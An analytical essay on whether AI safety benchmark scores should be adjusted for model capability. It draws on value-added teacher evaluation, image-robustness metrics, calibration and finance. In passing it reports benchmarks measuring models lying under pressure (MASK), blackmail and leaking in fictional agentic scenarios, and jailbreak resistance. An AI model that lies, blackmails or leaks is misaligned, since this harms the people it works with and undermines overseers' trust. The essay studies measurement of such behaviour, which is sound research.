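*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images paired with text, and reported much higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models had. The paper listed both the training data and the text as possible explanations, but the residual alone was not enough to distinguish them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned photographs and found that both had roughly the same effective robustness. Neither came close to the original CLIP, which suggests that its advantage came from its large and varied training data.

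A residual can also improve while the model gets worse. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist deliberately distorted images, and on one set of video frames their effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points. Yet the ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without the treatment. The same could happen with safety if a training method lowered the capability score of model E, from the five imaginary models above, from 80 to 60 and its safety score from 81 to 75. The original line predicts a safety score of 68 at a capability of 60, so E's residual would rise from +1 to +7 even though its safety score had fallen. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second number, which is how much the treatment changes accuracy on the new images.

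The adjusted AI safety ranks that Wang and colleagues computed differ considerably by developer. Among developers with at least three models in the extended panel, developer identity accounts for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. A supporter of adjustment could read this as evidence that some developers do better safety work. Wang and colleagues decline to draw any causal conclusion, partly because their capability composite may not capture how well models act as agents.

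### The law of conservation of judgment

Robertson, Akey and Simutin (2025) argue more generally, in *Noisy Factors in Law*, that an expert method that looks objective still depends on somebody's judgment. Making the method more technical moves that judgment somewhere else, often where nobody would think to look. They call this the law of conservation of judgment.

Robertson and colleagues' main example is the 2013 buyout of the computer company Dell, after which some shareholders asked a Delaware court to determine what the company had been worth. A judge could simply name a figure and give reasons. At the other extreme, the judge could accept the output of a machine-learning model. The expert who built the model would have used judgment in choosing the algorithm, training data and software, but probably could not explain how each choice affected the figure. The usual valuation methods fall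 between these extremes. An expert can defend some of the choices they involve, but few experts knew that one input, the standard Fama-French factor data, changes retroactively. Robertson and colleagues want courts to ask who is exercising the judgment and how well that person can explain it.

A capability-adjusted safety score contains many such choices, including the capability benchmarks, the panel of models and the rule for scoring the safety test. Wang and colleagues' audit shows how much the scoring rule can matter. On the same 18 models, with the same capability adjustment, results on R-Judge, where models label stored records as safe or unsafe, correlated with avoiding blackmail and leaks at:

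- +0.41 when the score was the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly
- +0.19 when it was the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe records
- −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records that a model caught

Eighteen models are too few to make these figures very reliable, but the choice of rule alone reversed the sign.

Adjusting scores for capability doesn't fix a bad scoring rule. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models with usable results. F1 also rises with capability on this test, so a weak model that always answered "unsafe" would probably get a high capability-adjusted score.

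Subtracting capability from a safety score is a judgment about what safety means, because it leaves out the danger that comes from capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests are normative, since they assess a model's potential to cause harm. On that view, one might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 is capable enough to help design weapons.

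Robertson and colleagues still want courts to use expert analysis, but they advise experts to begin with a simple method whose flaws are well known. If a more sophisticated method gives a different answer, the expert should be able to explain the difference by pointing to those flaws. For AI models, this would mean publishing the raw score first, then explaining why adjustment changes the ranking.

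### Corrupted images and the decline of a norm

Ren and colleagues make a more practical objection, that norms for controlling for capability "have historically been weak". Their main example is research on corrupted images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. (Hendrycks is also one of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*.) They proposed two measures for each kind of damage. Both use AlexNet, an older network, as a yardstick, and both add up error rates E over the five levels of severity:

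corruption error = ΣE(model) ÷ ΣE(AlexNet)

relative corruption error = Σ[E(model) − clean error(model)] ÷ Σ[E(AlexNet) − clean error(AlexNet)]

The clean error is the error rate on undamaged photographs, so the relative version measures how much a model's performance declines on damaged ones. Averaging each measure over the 15 kinds of damage gives the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE.

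A model can have a lower corruption error than AlexNet but a higher relative corruption error. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and, according to the figures in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), an average of 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise. The newer ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of clean images wrong, and its corruption error of 80% on this noise implies that it gets about 71% of the noisy images wrong. Noise therefore adds 47 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate and 45 to AlexNet's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of about 104%.

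The same thing happens across all 15 kinds of damage. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) report an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0% for ResNet-50. They conclude that the apparent gains in robustness since AlexNet were mostly gains in accuracy. The relative measure could still detect real progress, since ResNeXt-50 had a relative mCE of 88.6% with a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's.

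Some later work used only the measures that don't control for performance on clean images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports its ImageNet-C results as the average error and the mCE, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* calls the mCE the "established performance metric". But *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) uses the relative version of the mCE, so that better performance on clean images isn't counted as robustness, and describes that version as the standard one.

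Ren and colleagues cite the CLIP paper as their example of drift, which is an odd choice because that paper controls for accuracy by reporting effective robustness. They may have been thinking of its test images, which include ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified. Ren and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between scores on ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Effective robustness was still in use in 2023, when *Interpreting CLIP* called it a "natural metric" and used a fitted line with a correlation of 0.99.

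This history gives Ren and colleagues some support, but less than they suggest. One controlled measure became less popular while another became more popular in the same field, and a few papers cannot establish how common either practice was. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers who study how to detect unfamiliar inputs often hold the model constant, as the norms of that field require. Their stronger argument is that if a safety score rises with capability and becomes popular, developers will be under pressure to raise it in the easiest way, whatever its designers recommend.

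### Controls inside the test

A test with a built-in control leaves out the influence of capability from the start, so nobody has to remember to subtract it. Ren and colleagues' model for this is the calibration error, which is the Brier score without its refinement term. With c for a model's confidence in an answer, p for the share of right answers at that confidence and E[ ] for the average over all answers, the split is:

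Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement. They add up to the Brier score, which is the average of (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Since Y − c = (Y − p) + (p − c), squaring it gives (Y − p)², (p − c)² and a cross term. The cross term averages zero because Y − p averages zero within each confidence level. The average of (Y − p)² within each level is p(1 − p), which gives the refinement, and the average of (p − c)² is the calibration error.

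Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. It gets 40 of the first group right and 30 of the second. Its calibration error is 0.01 in the first group and zero in the second, for an average of 0.005. Its refinement is 0.16 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, for an average of 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the two averages, 0.205, and almost all of it comes from refinement.

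The contrast that Ren and colleagues found in chat models also holds for base language models and image classifiers. RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration error:

| Models | Brier score's correlation with accuracy | RMS calibration error's correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base language models | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Image classifiers | 98.5% | 15.2% |

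They note that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

Regressing Brier scores on accuracy would give a different result from dropping the refinement term. Three models that were right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and always expressed exactly that much confidence, would have Brier scores of 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09. All three would be perfectly calibrated, so dropping the refinement term would leave each with a score of zero. A straight line fitted to their Brier scores would make the middle model look 0.027 worse than predicted and the other two 0.013 better, only because a calibrated model's Brier score, p(1 − p), is a curved function of its accuracy p.

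*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to honesty. Many truthfulness tests compare a model's answers with the facts, which favours models that know more. MASK gives a model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement, and then asks it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it believes. An answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is correct. Across 27 models, the correlation with training computation was 87.3% for the accuracy of beliefs and −59.9% for honesty.

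### The defenders' reply

Defenders of adjustment can reply that a built-in control also involves a choice about what to leave out. Removing the refinement term from the Brier score removes both accuracy and information about how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time. One is always 75% confident. The other is certain on half the questions and right on all of them, and 50% confident on the rest and right on half of them. Both have zero calibration error, but the second has a better Brier score (0.125 against 0.1875, where lower is better) and is much more useful to anyone deciding which answers to check.

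MASK has a similar problem because its honesty score is the share of cases in which a model does not lie, including cases where the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, for a score of 73.4%, yet no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. At least 27 points of Claude's score therefore came from cases where it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

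Counting questions on which a model has no belief as not lies makes the score depend on capability again, because larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a smaller model has beliefs about 40% of the questions and a larger one about 90%, and each lies on half of the questions it has beliefs about. Their honesty scores would be 80% and 55%. This effect may explain some of the negative correlation between honesty and computation. A researcher could exclude the cases without a belief, but that is another choice about what to count.

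New tests also don't help anyone interpret the ones that developers already report. A reader who sees a higher TruthfulQA score still needs to know how much of the gain to expect from capability alone. It also isn't obvious which new test should replace an old one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks sharing a label such as refusal or bias often ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders, so choosing a benchmark also means choosing a definition of the label.

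Since both approaches involve judgment, the case for adjustment depends largely on how well it works in practice. The two sides disagree about five questions of fact:

1. **Does sorting bias the adjusted score?** Supporters think that a good baseline captures most of the advantages units start with. Critics such as the economist Jesse Rothstein argue that schools assign pupils to teachers in ways that earlier scores miss.
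2. **Does the result depend on the chosen baseline?** Supporters expect reasonable baselines to give similar answers, while critics point to Richard Roll's argument that nobody can observe the true market portfolio.
3. **Are individual scores stable enough to rank?** An adjustment that works on average may still leave too much noise to distinguish one teacher, fund or model from another.
4. **What happens when adjusted scores carry rewards?** Supporters expect people to do better work, and critics expect them to game the measure, as Campbell's law predicts.
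5. **Do adjusted scores predict outcomes outside the test?** If they do, the residual contains something useful, whatever one calls it.

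## Whether sorting biases the adjusted score

Schools have many reasons not to assign pupils to teachers at random. A principal may group pupils of similar ability so the teacher can aim lessons at one level, or spread strong and weak pupils across classes. *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation* (Rothstein, 2009) describes other practices. A teacher who is good at teaching reading may get the pupils who struggle with it. Principals separate children who cause trouble together, and some give the easiest pupils to a teacher they want to reward and the troublemakers to one they hope will leave. Parents who think the choice of teacher matters also try to influence it.

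Sorting bias is the error in an adjusted score that arises when a teacher regularly gets pupils with advantages or disadvantages the model doesn't measure. Suppose two pupils each scored 60 last year, but one had a cold on the day of the test and normally scores 70. A principal who knows them can tell them apart, but a model that controls for last year's score treats them as equals. If one teacher keeps getting pupils whose last scores were unusually low for them, the model will credit that teacher with their return to normal.

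### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, divides a class's average residual into four parts:

average residual = μ + b + v + e

Here μ is the teacher's true effect, b is the part of the sorting effect that recurs every year, v is the part that changes from year to year, and e is noise, such as a dog barking during the test. Averaging over several years of classes reduces v and e, as does shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. Neither reduces b relative to μ, so a district with twenty years of records could have a very precise estimate of μ + b rather than of μ.

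The size of b depends partly on how much the school knows about its pupils beyond the data in the model. In the 2009 article, Rothstein used the records of 49,453 North Carolina pupils to see how well a school could predict fifth-grade reading scores. The fourth-grade reading score explained 63.5% of the variation within schools. Adding five other earlier scores and 28 further traits, such as parents' education and time spent on homework, raised this to nearly 70%. Correcting for measurement error in the fifth-grade test raised the two figures to 76% and 84%. A principal with the school's files could therefore predict next year's results noticeably better than a model with a single prior score, and one who had also met the children could probably do better still.

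Some sorting takes place between schools. *Teacher-Student Matching and the Assessment of Teacher Effectiveness* (Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor, 2006) found that more highly qualified teachers in North Carolina tended to have more advantaged pupils. But in the large urban district that Chetty and colleagues studied, 85% of the variation in teachers' value added was within schools. An extra $10,000 of parental income was associated with an increase of less than 0.0001 standard deviations in teacher value added. The association may be this small because families can choose schools more easily than teachers.

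### The falsification test

Rothstein's best-known argument starts from the fact that a fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what pupils learned in fourth grade. If a value-added model still finds that fifth-grade teachers have "effects" on fourth-grade learning, those "effects" must reflect which pupils were assigned to each teacher.

Rothstein found large effects of this kind in North Carolina. Fourth-grade gains varied across fifth-grade classrooms nearly as much as fifth-grade gains did. This distorts teacher scores based on pupils' gains, because pupils tend to gain less after an unusually good year and more after a poor one. A pupil whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average will fall about 0.4 standard deviations short of the average gain in fifth grade. Teachers will therefore tend to score too low when their new class has just had an excellent year, and too high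 when it has just had a poor one.

The test shows that schools sort pupils, but it does not directly measure the bias. Rothstein calculates that if schools assign pupils using only information that the analyst also has, the most common models have important biases but some feasible models have almost none. If schools also use information that the analyst lacks, even the best feasible model may be substantially biased. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone how much of this extra information principals use.

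Other economists, including Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012) in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, argue that an unbiased model can fail the test. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2016) showed this in *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models* by simulating a school system in which the value-added estimates were unbiased by design. They then regressed pupils' previous gains on the value added of their current teachers. The slope should have been zero, but it was 0.7.

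The cause was a shock that affected several grades at once. Suppose the honours curriculum matches the 1995 state test unusually well, so scores rise in both the fifth-grade and sixth-grade honours classes. This raises the sixth-grade teacher's estimate, which uses the 1995 scores, and also the 1995 gains of the fifth-graders who will enter that teacher's class in 1996. The estimate and the gains are then correlated even though nobody has sorted pupils on their gains. When Chetty and colleagues replaced the estimates with the simulated teachers' true effects, the slope fell to zero.

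An analyst would have to know how such shocks work to correct for them. In the simulations, a wrong assumption about how strongly the shocks were shared between grades was enough to make the corrected test misleading too. Chetty and colleagues conclude that randomised experiments are a better way to look for bias.

### Teachers' "effects" on height

Another check is to apply a model to something that teachers cannot change. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) used records of more than 360,000 New York City pupils in grades 4 and 5, including heights from annual school fitness checks. They fitted common value-added models with height in place of test scores. A fourth-grade teacher one standard deviation above average appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.65 inches, to pupils' height. The corresponding estimates for test scores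 were 0.29 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.26 in English.

Bitler and colleagues found little evidence that sorting produced this result by regularly giving some teachers children who were about to have a growth spurt. More than 60% of the city's schools appeared to group pupils by earlier achievement, but there was little sign of grouping by height. A teacher's height effect in one year barely predicted the same teacher's effect in another, whereas effects on achievement did persist. Teachers who seemed to make pupils taller were no more likely to seem good at raising test scores.

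Most of the height effect seems to come from differences between classes that last only one year. Chance doesn't explain all of it, because the effects varied less when the researchers randomly shuffled pupils among teachers than they did in the real data. Measuring one whole class with shoes on, for example, would produce this kind of difference. Models that separate a teacher's lasting effect from one-year classroom differences correctly estimated zero effect on height. But these models need several years of classes per teacher, and school systems that want a score for each year often don't use them.

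The study therefore supports sorting bias less strongly than its main result suggests. Bitler and colleagues can't rule out sorting on unmeasured traits, but the evidence points mostly to v and e in Rothstein's equation rather than to b. Several years of data can reduce both v and e.

### Random assignment

Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran the experiment used to define an unbiased forecast. For *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008), they estimated the value added of Los Angeles teachers from years when classrooms were assigned as usual, then assigned teachers to classrooms at random. According to NCTQ, an American teacher-policy research group, Kane and Staiger persuaded principals to let them allocate classrooms within 78 pairs of teachers.

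Every value-added model that Kane and Staiger tried predicted scores under random assignment. The models that controlled for pupils' prior scores gave unbiased predictions, and adding the class's average characteristics made them more accurate. According to Bitler and colleagues, the larger Measures of Effective Teaching project replicated the finding in 2013.

These experiments are hard to dismiss because a lottery, rather than the usual sorting, decides which pupils each teacher gets. But they cover only schools whose principals agreed to take part, and they randomise within schools, so they provide little evidence on whether the scores are fair to teachers in different schools, whom a district-wide ranking has to compare. They are also small by the standards of this literature, so they could miss a modest bias.

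### Teachers who move

Chetty and colleagues avoided some of these limits by using staff turnover across a whole district. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade teachers, and an average teacher, with a forecast of zero, replaces one with a forecast of +0.2. The average forecast for the grade falls by 0.05, so if the forecasts are unbiased, the next year's fourth-graders should score 0.05 lower than the previous year's. If half of the departing teacher's apparent advantage came from getting better pupils, scores should fall by only 0.025, because the school still has such pupils, now taught by someone else.

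The design assumes that teacher turnover is unrelated to changes in the pupils. Chetty and colleagues thought this plausible, since few parents would immediately move a child to another school because one teacher had left. They estimated the forecast bias at 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 9.1%. Using tax records, they also found that leaving out parents' characteristics, such as household income and the mother's age at the child's birth, caused a bias of at most 0.3%. Leaving out pupils' scores from two years earlier caused a bias of at most 2.6%.

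### The North Carolina replication

Rothstein repeated the turnover study with North Carolina data and found the same basic result. When the average forecast of a grade's teachers rose by one point, scores rose by 1.03 points, close to the one-point rise expected if the forecasts were unbiased.

Rothstein then looked at the same pupils' scores from the year before, when those teachers had not yet taught them. If turnover were effectively random, these earlier scores should not have changed with the teachers' forecasts. But they rose by 0.144 points for each one-point increase in the forecast, so grades that gained better-rated teachers were also gaining better-prepared pupils. When Rothstein subtracted the earlier scores to measure growth, the slope fell from 1.03 to 0.889. It did not exceed 0.93 in any version that accounted for pupils' preparation.

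Much of the problem came from missing classrooms. The original study left out teachers with no other years of data, because they had no forecast. Rothstein put them back with an estimated forecast and got a preferred slope of around 0.85, or a forecast bias of about 15%.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* that the earlier-scores test fails because, as their simulations had shown, a teacher's forecast comes partly from old test scores. When a teacher moves up a grade with their pupils, for example, the same scores can appear on both sides of the regression. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the slope on earlier scores in their own data dropped from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and the estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014), in *Validating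 Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, also attributed the pattern to a mechanical relationship.

Rothstein answered that the test also failed when the predictions used only traits such as race and eligibility for free school meals. Old test scores cannot explain that failure. Chetty and colleagues replied that they had found no such correlation in New York, where they could use parents' income.

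Chetty and colleagues pointed out that schools with data on every classroom showed no evidence of bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles. Rothstein considered those estimates too imprecise to settle the question. Chetty and colleagues disagreed and argued that estimating forecasts for the missing teachers would make the bias look larger than it is, even if those teachers were missing at random.

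The disagreement about forecast bias is smaller than its tone might suggest. Chetty and colleagues compare the shares of the forecast differences between teachers that reflect real effects on pupils:

| Estimate | Share that reflects real effects |
|---|---|
| New York, comparing grades within the same school and year | 95.7% |
| North Carolina, controlling for earlier scores | 93.3% |
| North Carolina, also including teachers with estimated forecasts | 86.0% |

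They argue that the choice among these figures hardly affects whether a district would gain from using value added. That seems right for a district deciding on average which teachers to retain, since a forecast bias of 10% reduces the expected gain by 10%.

### Why an average can hide individual errors

A teacher facing dismissal has a different concern, which is whether that particular score is right. Forecast bias doesn't measure this. In Rothstein's notation, where V is a variance and cov a covariance, the slope in the ideal experiment is

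λ = [V(μ) + cov(μ, b)] ÷ [V(μ) + V(b) + 2cov(μ, b)]

If sorting is unrelated to how good teachers are, the covariance is zero and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + r), where r is the variance of the bias divided by the variance of true effects. A slope of 0.85 gives an r of about 0.18. Rothstein puts the range at 10% to 20% under this assumption.

But the covariance between the bias and teachers' true effects may not be zero. If a principal gives difficult pupils to the best teachers, those teachers' scores are too low and the covariance is negative. The errors then partly cancel in the average slope but are just as large for each teacher. Rothstein cites an estimate by Hedvig Horváth that the correlation is −0.3, which would put the variance of the bias at nearly 35% of the variance of true effects. With no restriction on the correlation, the figure could be from 4% to 100%.

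Bias looks smaller as a percentage of variance than it does in standard deviations. If the variance of the bias is 10% of the variance of true teacher effects, the standard deviation of the bias is 32% of the standard deviation of true effects. If the bias has 35% of the variance, it has 59% of the standard deviation. A bias that large would often change the ranking of two teachers with unusual classes.

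Chetty and colleagues agree that the turnover design cannot determine how biased individual scores are. They note that this bias could exceed Rothstein's figures even if forecast bias were smaller than their own estimate. They want new experiments to measure the bias in individual scores directly.

School admission lotteries offer a related test. When a popular school admits students by lottery, winners and losers differ only by chance, so the later gap between their test scores measures what the school contributed. Researchers can compare that gap with the one the school's value-added score predicted. Chetty and colleagues cite lottery studies by David Deming and by Joshua Angrist's team, and describe the estimates of forecast bias from such studies as "quite stable across settings". Angrist's team used lotteries in Boston and found bias in conventional school scores, but concluded that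 decisions based on scores that control for past achievement would still be likely to raise achievement substantially.

The evidence suggests that adjusting for students' prior scores removes most of the sorting bias in teachers' scores on average. The bias in any one teacher's score is still largely unknown.

### Capability and safety effort rise together

Sorting takes a different form with AI models, because the developer controls both capability and safety effort. Newer models tend to have more of both, because developers keep scaling up training and safety techniques keep accumulating.

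*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the *Safetywashing* results on the forum LessWrong. A reader named shash42 objected in the comments that more capable models came out later and had probably received more safety work, which could by itself explain the correlation between capability and safety scores. The reader expected the correlation to change as developers' practices changed. For instance, if developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, tests of such knowledge would start to show a positive correlation.

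Some algebra shows what this does to a capability-adjusted safety score. Leaving out constants, suppose that

safety = β × capability + γ × effort + luck

Here β is the true effect of a point of capability on the safety score and γ is the effect of a unit of safety effort. Suppose also that effort tends to rise with capability:

effort = δ × capability + u

where u is any effort beyond what is usual for a model that capable. Putting the second equation into the first gives

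safety = (β + γδ) × capability + γu + luck

An analyst who has no data on effort and regresses safety on capability across all models will estimate a slope of about β + γδ instead of β. The extra γδ comes from effort, not capability. The residual contains only γu and luck, so a developer gets credit for working harder than its peers at the same capability but not for the work that usually accompanies that capability.

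In the example of five imaginary models, the fitted slope was 0.6. Suppose capability accounts for only 0.3 of this and effort for the other 0.3. The panel's average capability is 60 and its average safety score is 68, so the line that adjusts only for capability's own effect is 50 + 0.3c.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Residual with a slope of 0.6 | Predicted safety with a slope of 0.3 | Residual with a slope of 0.3 |
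|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 53 | −3 | 62 | −9 |
| B | 50 | 69 | +7 | 65 | +4 |
| C | 60 | 64 | −4 | 68 | −4 |
| D | 70 | 73 | −1 | 71 | +2 |
| E | 80 | 81 | +1 | 74 | +7 |

With a slope of 0.3, Model E replaces B at the top, and A falls from fourth place to last. E overtakes B at any slope below 0.4, so B loses first place if effort accounts for more than a third of the fitted slope. The analyst can't tell from the ten scores whether it does, because both explanations fit them equally well.

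The same bias occurs on tests where capability lowers the score, as Ren and colleagues found it does on WMDP. If the developers of strong models also work harder to remove hazardous knowledge, the fitted line falls less steeply than it would from capability alone, and the adjusted score again understates their work. If effort instead declines as capability rises, perhaps because developers are racing to release their best models, the error reverses and the strongest models receive adjusted scores that are too high.

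### Slopes within teachers and within developers

Value-added researchers have a remedy for a similar problem. As noted earlier, Chetty and colleagues estimate the slope only from differences between pupils who had the same teacher. They do this by giving each teacher a separate intercept, αⱼ:

score = αⱼ + β × controls

Once the analyst has β, the teacher's contribution goes back into the residual.

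The separate intercepts made little difference in schools. When Chetty and colleagues left them out, the value-added estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals, because most of the variation in pupils' traits is within classrooms. The intercepts could matter more for AI, where capability and safety effort may both differ greatly between developers.

The equivalent for AI is to give each developer its own intercept and estimate the slope from differences between models by the same developer. Suppose one developer made models A and C, a second made B and D, and a third made only E. Between A and C, safety rises by 11 points for 20 points of capability, a slope of 0.55. Between B and D, it rises by 4 points for 20, a slope of 0.2. E provides no information about the slope because its developer has no other model to compare it with. The combined estimate is 0.375, and the residuals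 for A to E become −7.5, +4.75, −4, +1.25 and +5.5. E again ranks first, but only 0.75 points ahead of B.

Estimating the slope within each developer would remove lasting differences between developers, such as one company having a larger safety team throughout, but not growth in safety effort from one model to the next at the same company. Pupils in a class share a teacher for the year, but a developer's 2026 model may have had far more safety work than its 2024 model. The within-developer slope would then still include some effort, and might include as much as the pooled slope does.

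Comparing models with the same safety training would come closer to the classroom case. In reply to shash42, adamk (Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind *Safetywashing*) wrote that the method makes most sense for models in the same class (built with the same mix of techniques) or even the same family. He agreed that a correlation does not establish a causal link between capability and a safety property.

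Much safety work takes place in the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If that work were producing the correlations, they should be much weaker among base models. Khoja reported that adamk and colleagues did see different correlations for base and chat models on several tests, but that the difference was "smaller and less consistent than we expected". This suggests that effort in later training was not the main source of the correlations among 2024 models on those tests. The result is weaker evidence about current models, which may have had much more safety training.

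### Differences within and between developers

Wang and colleagues come closest to a within-developer analysis of recent models. In their extended panel, six developers had at least four models each. For each developer, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and two safety measures: avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks.

| Developer | Models | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks | Correlation of capability with resisting jailbreaks |
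|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| All models pooled | 40 or 41 | −0.16 | +0.34 |

The average correlations within developers are close to the pooled correlations. If the developers of the most capable models did more safety work on everything they released, the pooled correlations should be clearly higher than the averages within developers. The pooled correlation is a little higher for jailbreaks and almost the same for blackmail and leaks.

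That is mildly reassuring, but the individual rows are more informative than the averages. More capable models were safer on both measures at OpenAI and Anthropic and less safe on both at Google, Meta and Mistral. If capability had one fixed effect on safety and little else changed between a developer's models, the correlations should have the same sign at every developer. The disagreement could mean that effort rises with capability at some companies and not at others, or it could be chance. With four models there are only 24 possible orderings, so a perfect reversal like Mistral's would occur one time in 24 even if capability and safety were unrelated. Rank correlations also don't measure how many points of safety go with a point of capability, so an analyst could not use these figures directly in an adjustment.

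Differences between developers persist after adjustment, and they don't depend on any single company. When Wang and colleagues leave out one developer at a time, developer identity still accounts for 27–39% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 41–69% of that in resisting jailbreaks. Among the more capable models, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks range from 0.01 to 1.00.

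Those differences may overstate or understate how much the developers' safety work differs. The pooled adjustment has already removed the effect of any safety work that correlates with capability, which could make the differences too small. Variation in the models' skill as agents, which the capability composite leaves out, could make them too large.

The pooled correlation also seems to depend on which models are in the panel, as shash42 suggested it might. Among the 21 models in the original panel, more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44. Among the 19 models that Wang and colleagues added, the correlation was +0.07. Over the same expansion, the correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Growing safety effort on newer, stronger models would raise both correlations, but Wang and colleagues don't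 claim that it did, because both changes could be due to chance.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A developer can train copies of the same model in different ways, whereas a school can't teach the same class twice with different teachers. In one experiment, the developer could give each copy of a base model a randomly chosen amount of safety training. The copies would start with equal capability, so differences in their safety scores would measure γ, the effect of effort. The developer would need to measure capability again afterwards, in case the safety training had reduced it.

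A second experiment would measure β by applying one fixed safety recipe to models of several sizes from the same family. If β were close to the pooled slope, effort would account for little of the correlation, and the usual residuals would be a reasonable guide. If β were half the pooled slope, as in the example with the five models, those residuals would understate the work done on the strongest models. The same recipe might also work better on larger models, in which case the effects of capability and effort would not be additive and no single slope could separate them.

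Outside researchers could run a cheaper version using base models whose weights anyone can download. Several organisations often build their own assistants on the same base model, so the assistants start with the same capability but receive different training afterwards. Researchers could also imitate the teacher-turnover test by finding developers that adopted a new safety method between two models of similar capability, and checking whether the score changed by as much as the method had changed it elsewhere.

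The most direct solution would be data on effort, such as the computing time, staff and training data that went into safety work on each model. An analyst could then include effort in the regression and estimate β and γ together. Dollars or hours would be a crude measure, since safety teams differ in skill, but even a crude measure would help to show how closely effort follows capability (δ), which is what an analyst most needs to know and currently has to guess.

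## Whether the result depends on the chosen baseline

Even after correcting for safety effort, the analyst would have to choose a capability measure, and two sensible measures may rank the same models differently. The equivalent choice is relatively easy for schools. Chetty and colleagues found that controlling for pupils' earlier scores removes most of the bias and that further controls change little. Investors have found the choice much harder, and some of the reasons also apply to AI.

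### Roll's critique of the market benchmark

Jensen's alpha compares a fund with the market. In the CAPM, the market is a portfolio of every asset, weighted by value, including assets that nobody trades on an exchange, such as people's future earnings. Nobody can observe this portfolio, so analysts use a share index as a proxy. Roll (1977), in *A Critique of the Asset Pricing Theory's Tests*, argued that this substitution matters far more than it seems to.

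The argument begins with some arithmetic about past returns. In any set of assets, some combinations will turn out to have been efficient, meaning that no other combination with the same variance had a higher average return. Let m be one of these, and let z be the portfolio on the same frontier that was uncorrelated with m. Then for every asset j in the set,

average return of j = (1 − βⱼ) × average return of z + βⱼ × average return of m

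where βⱼ is the beta of j against m. This is an identity, so it holds exactly for any returns at all, whether or not the CAPM is true. If z happened to earn the same as government bills, the equation is the CAPM line with no alpha left over.

Roll argues that if an analyst computes the Jensen measure with an index that was efficient over the period, every alpha before expenses will be zero. Alphas can differ from zero only if the index was inefficient. But the CAPM's only testable prediction is that the market portfolio is efficient, so an inefficient index isn't the benchmark the theory calls for, and Roll asks what justifies using it to judge performance. An alpha of 2% could mean that the manager has skill or that the index was the wrong portfolio, and the regression can't separate the two.

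Roll warns that the exact composition of a market proxy matters, even though it looks unimportant because he expects most reasonable proxies to be highly correlated with one another and with the true market. A well-known 1972 study by Fischer Black, Michael Jensen and Myron Scholes rejected the standard CAPM, but Roll found that their data also contained an efficient portfolio that fitted the model perfectly and had a correlation of 0.895 with the index they used. He admits that this portfolio may not have been a sensible market proxy, since it might have required negative holdings of some assets.

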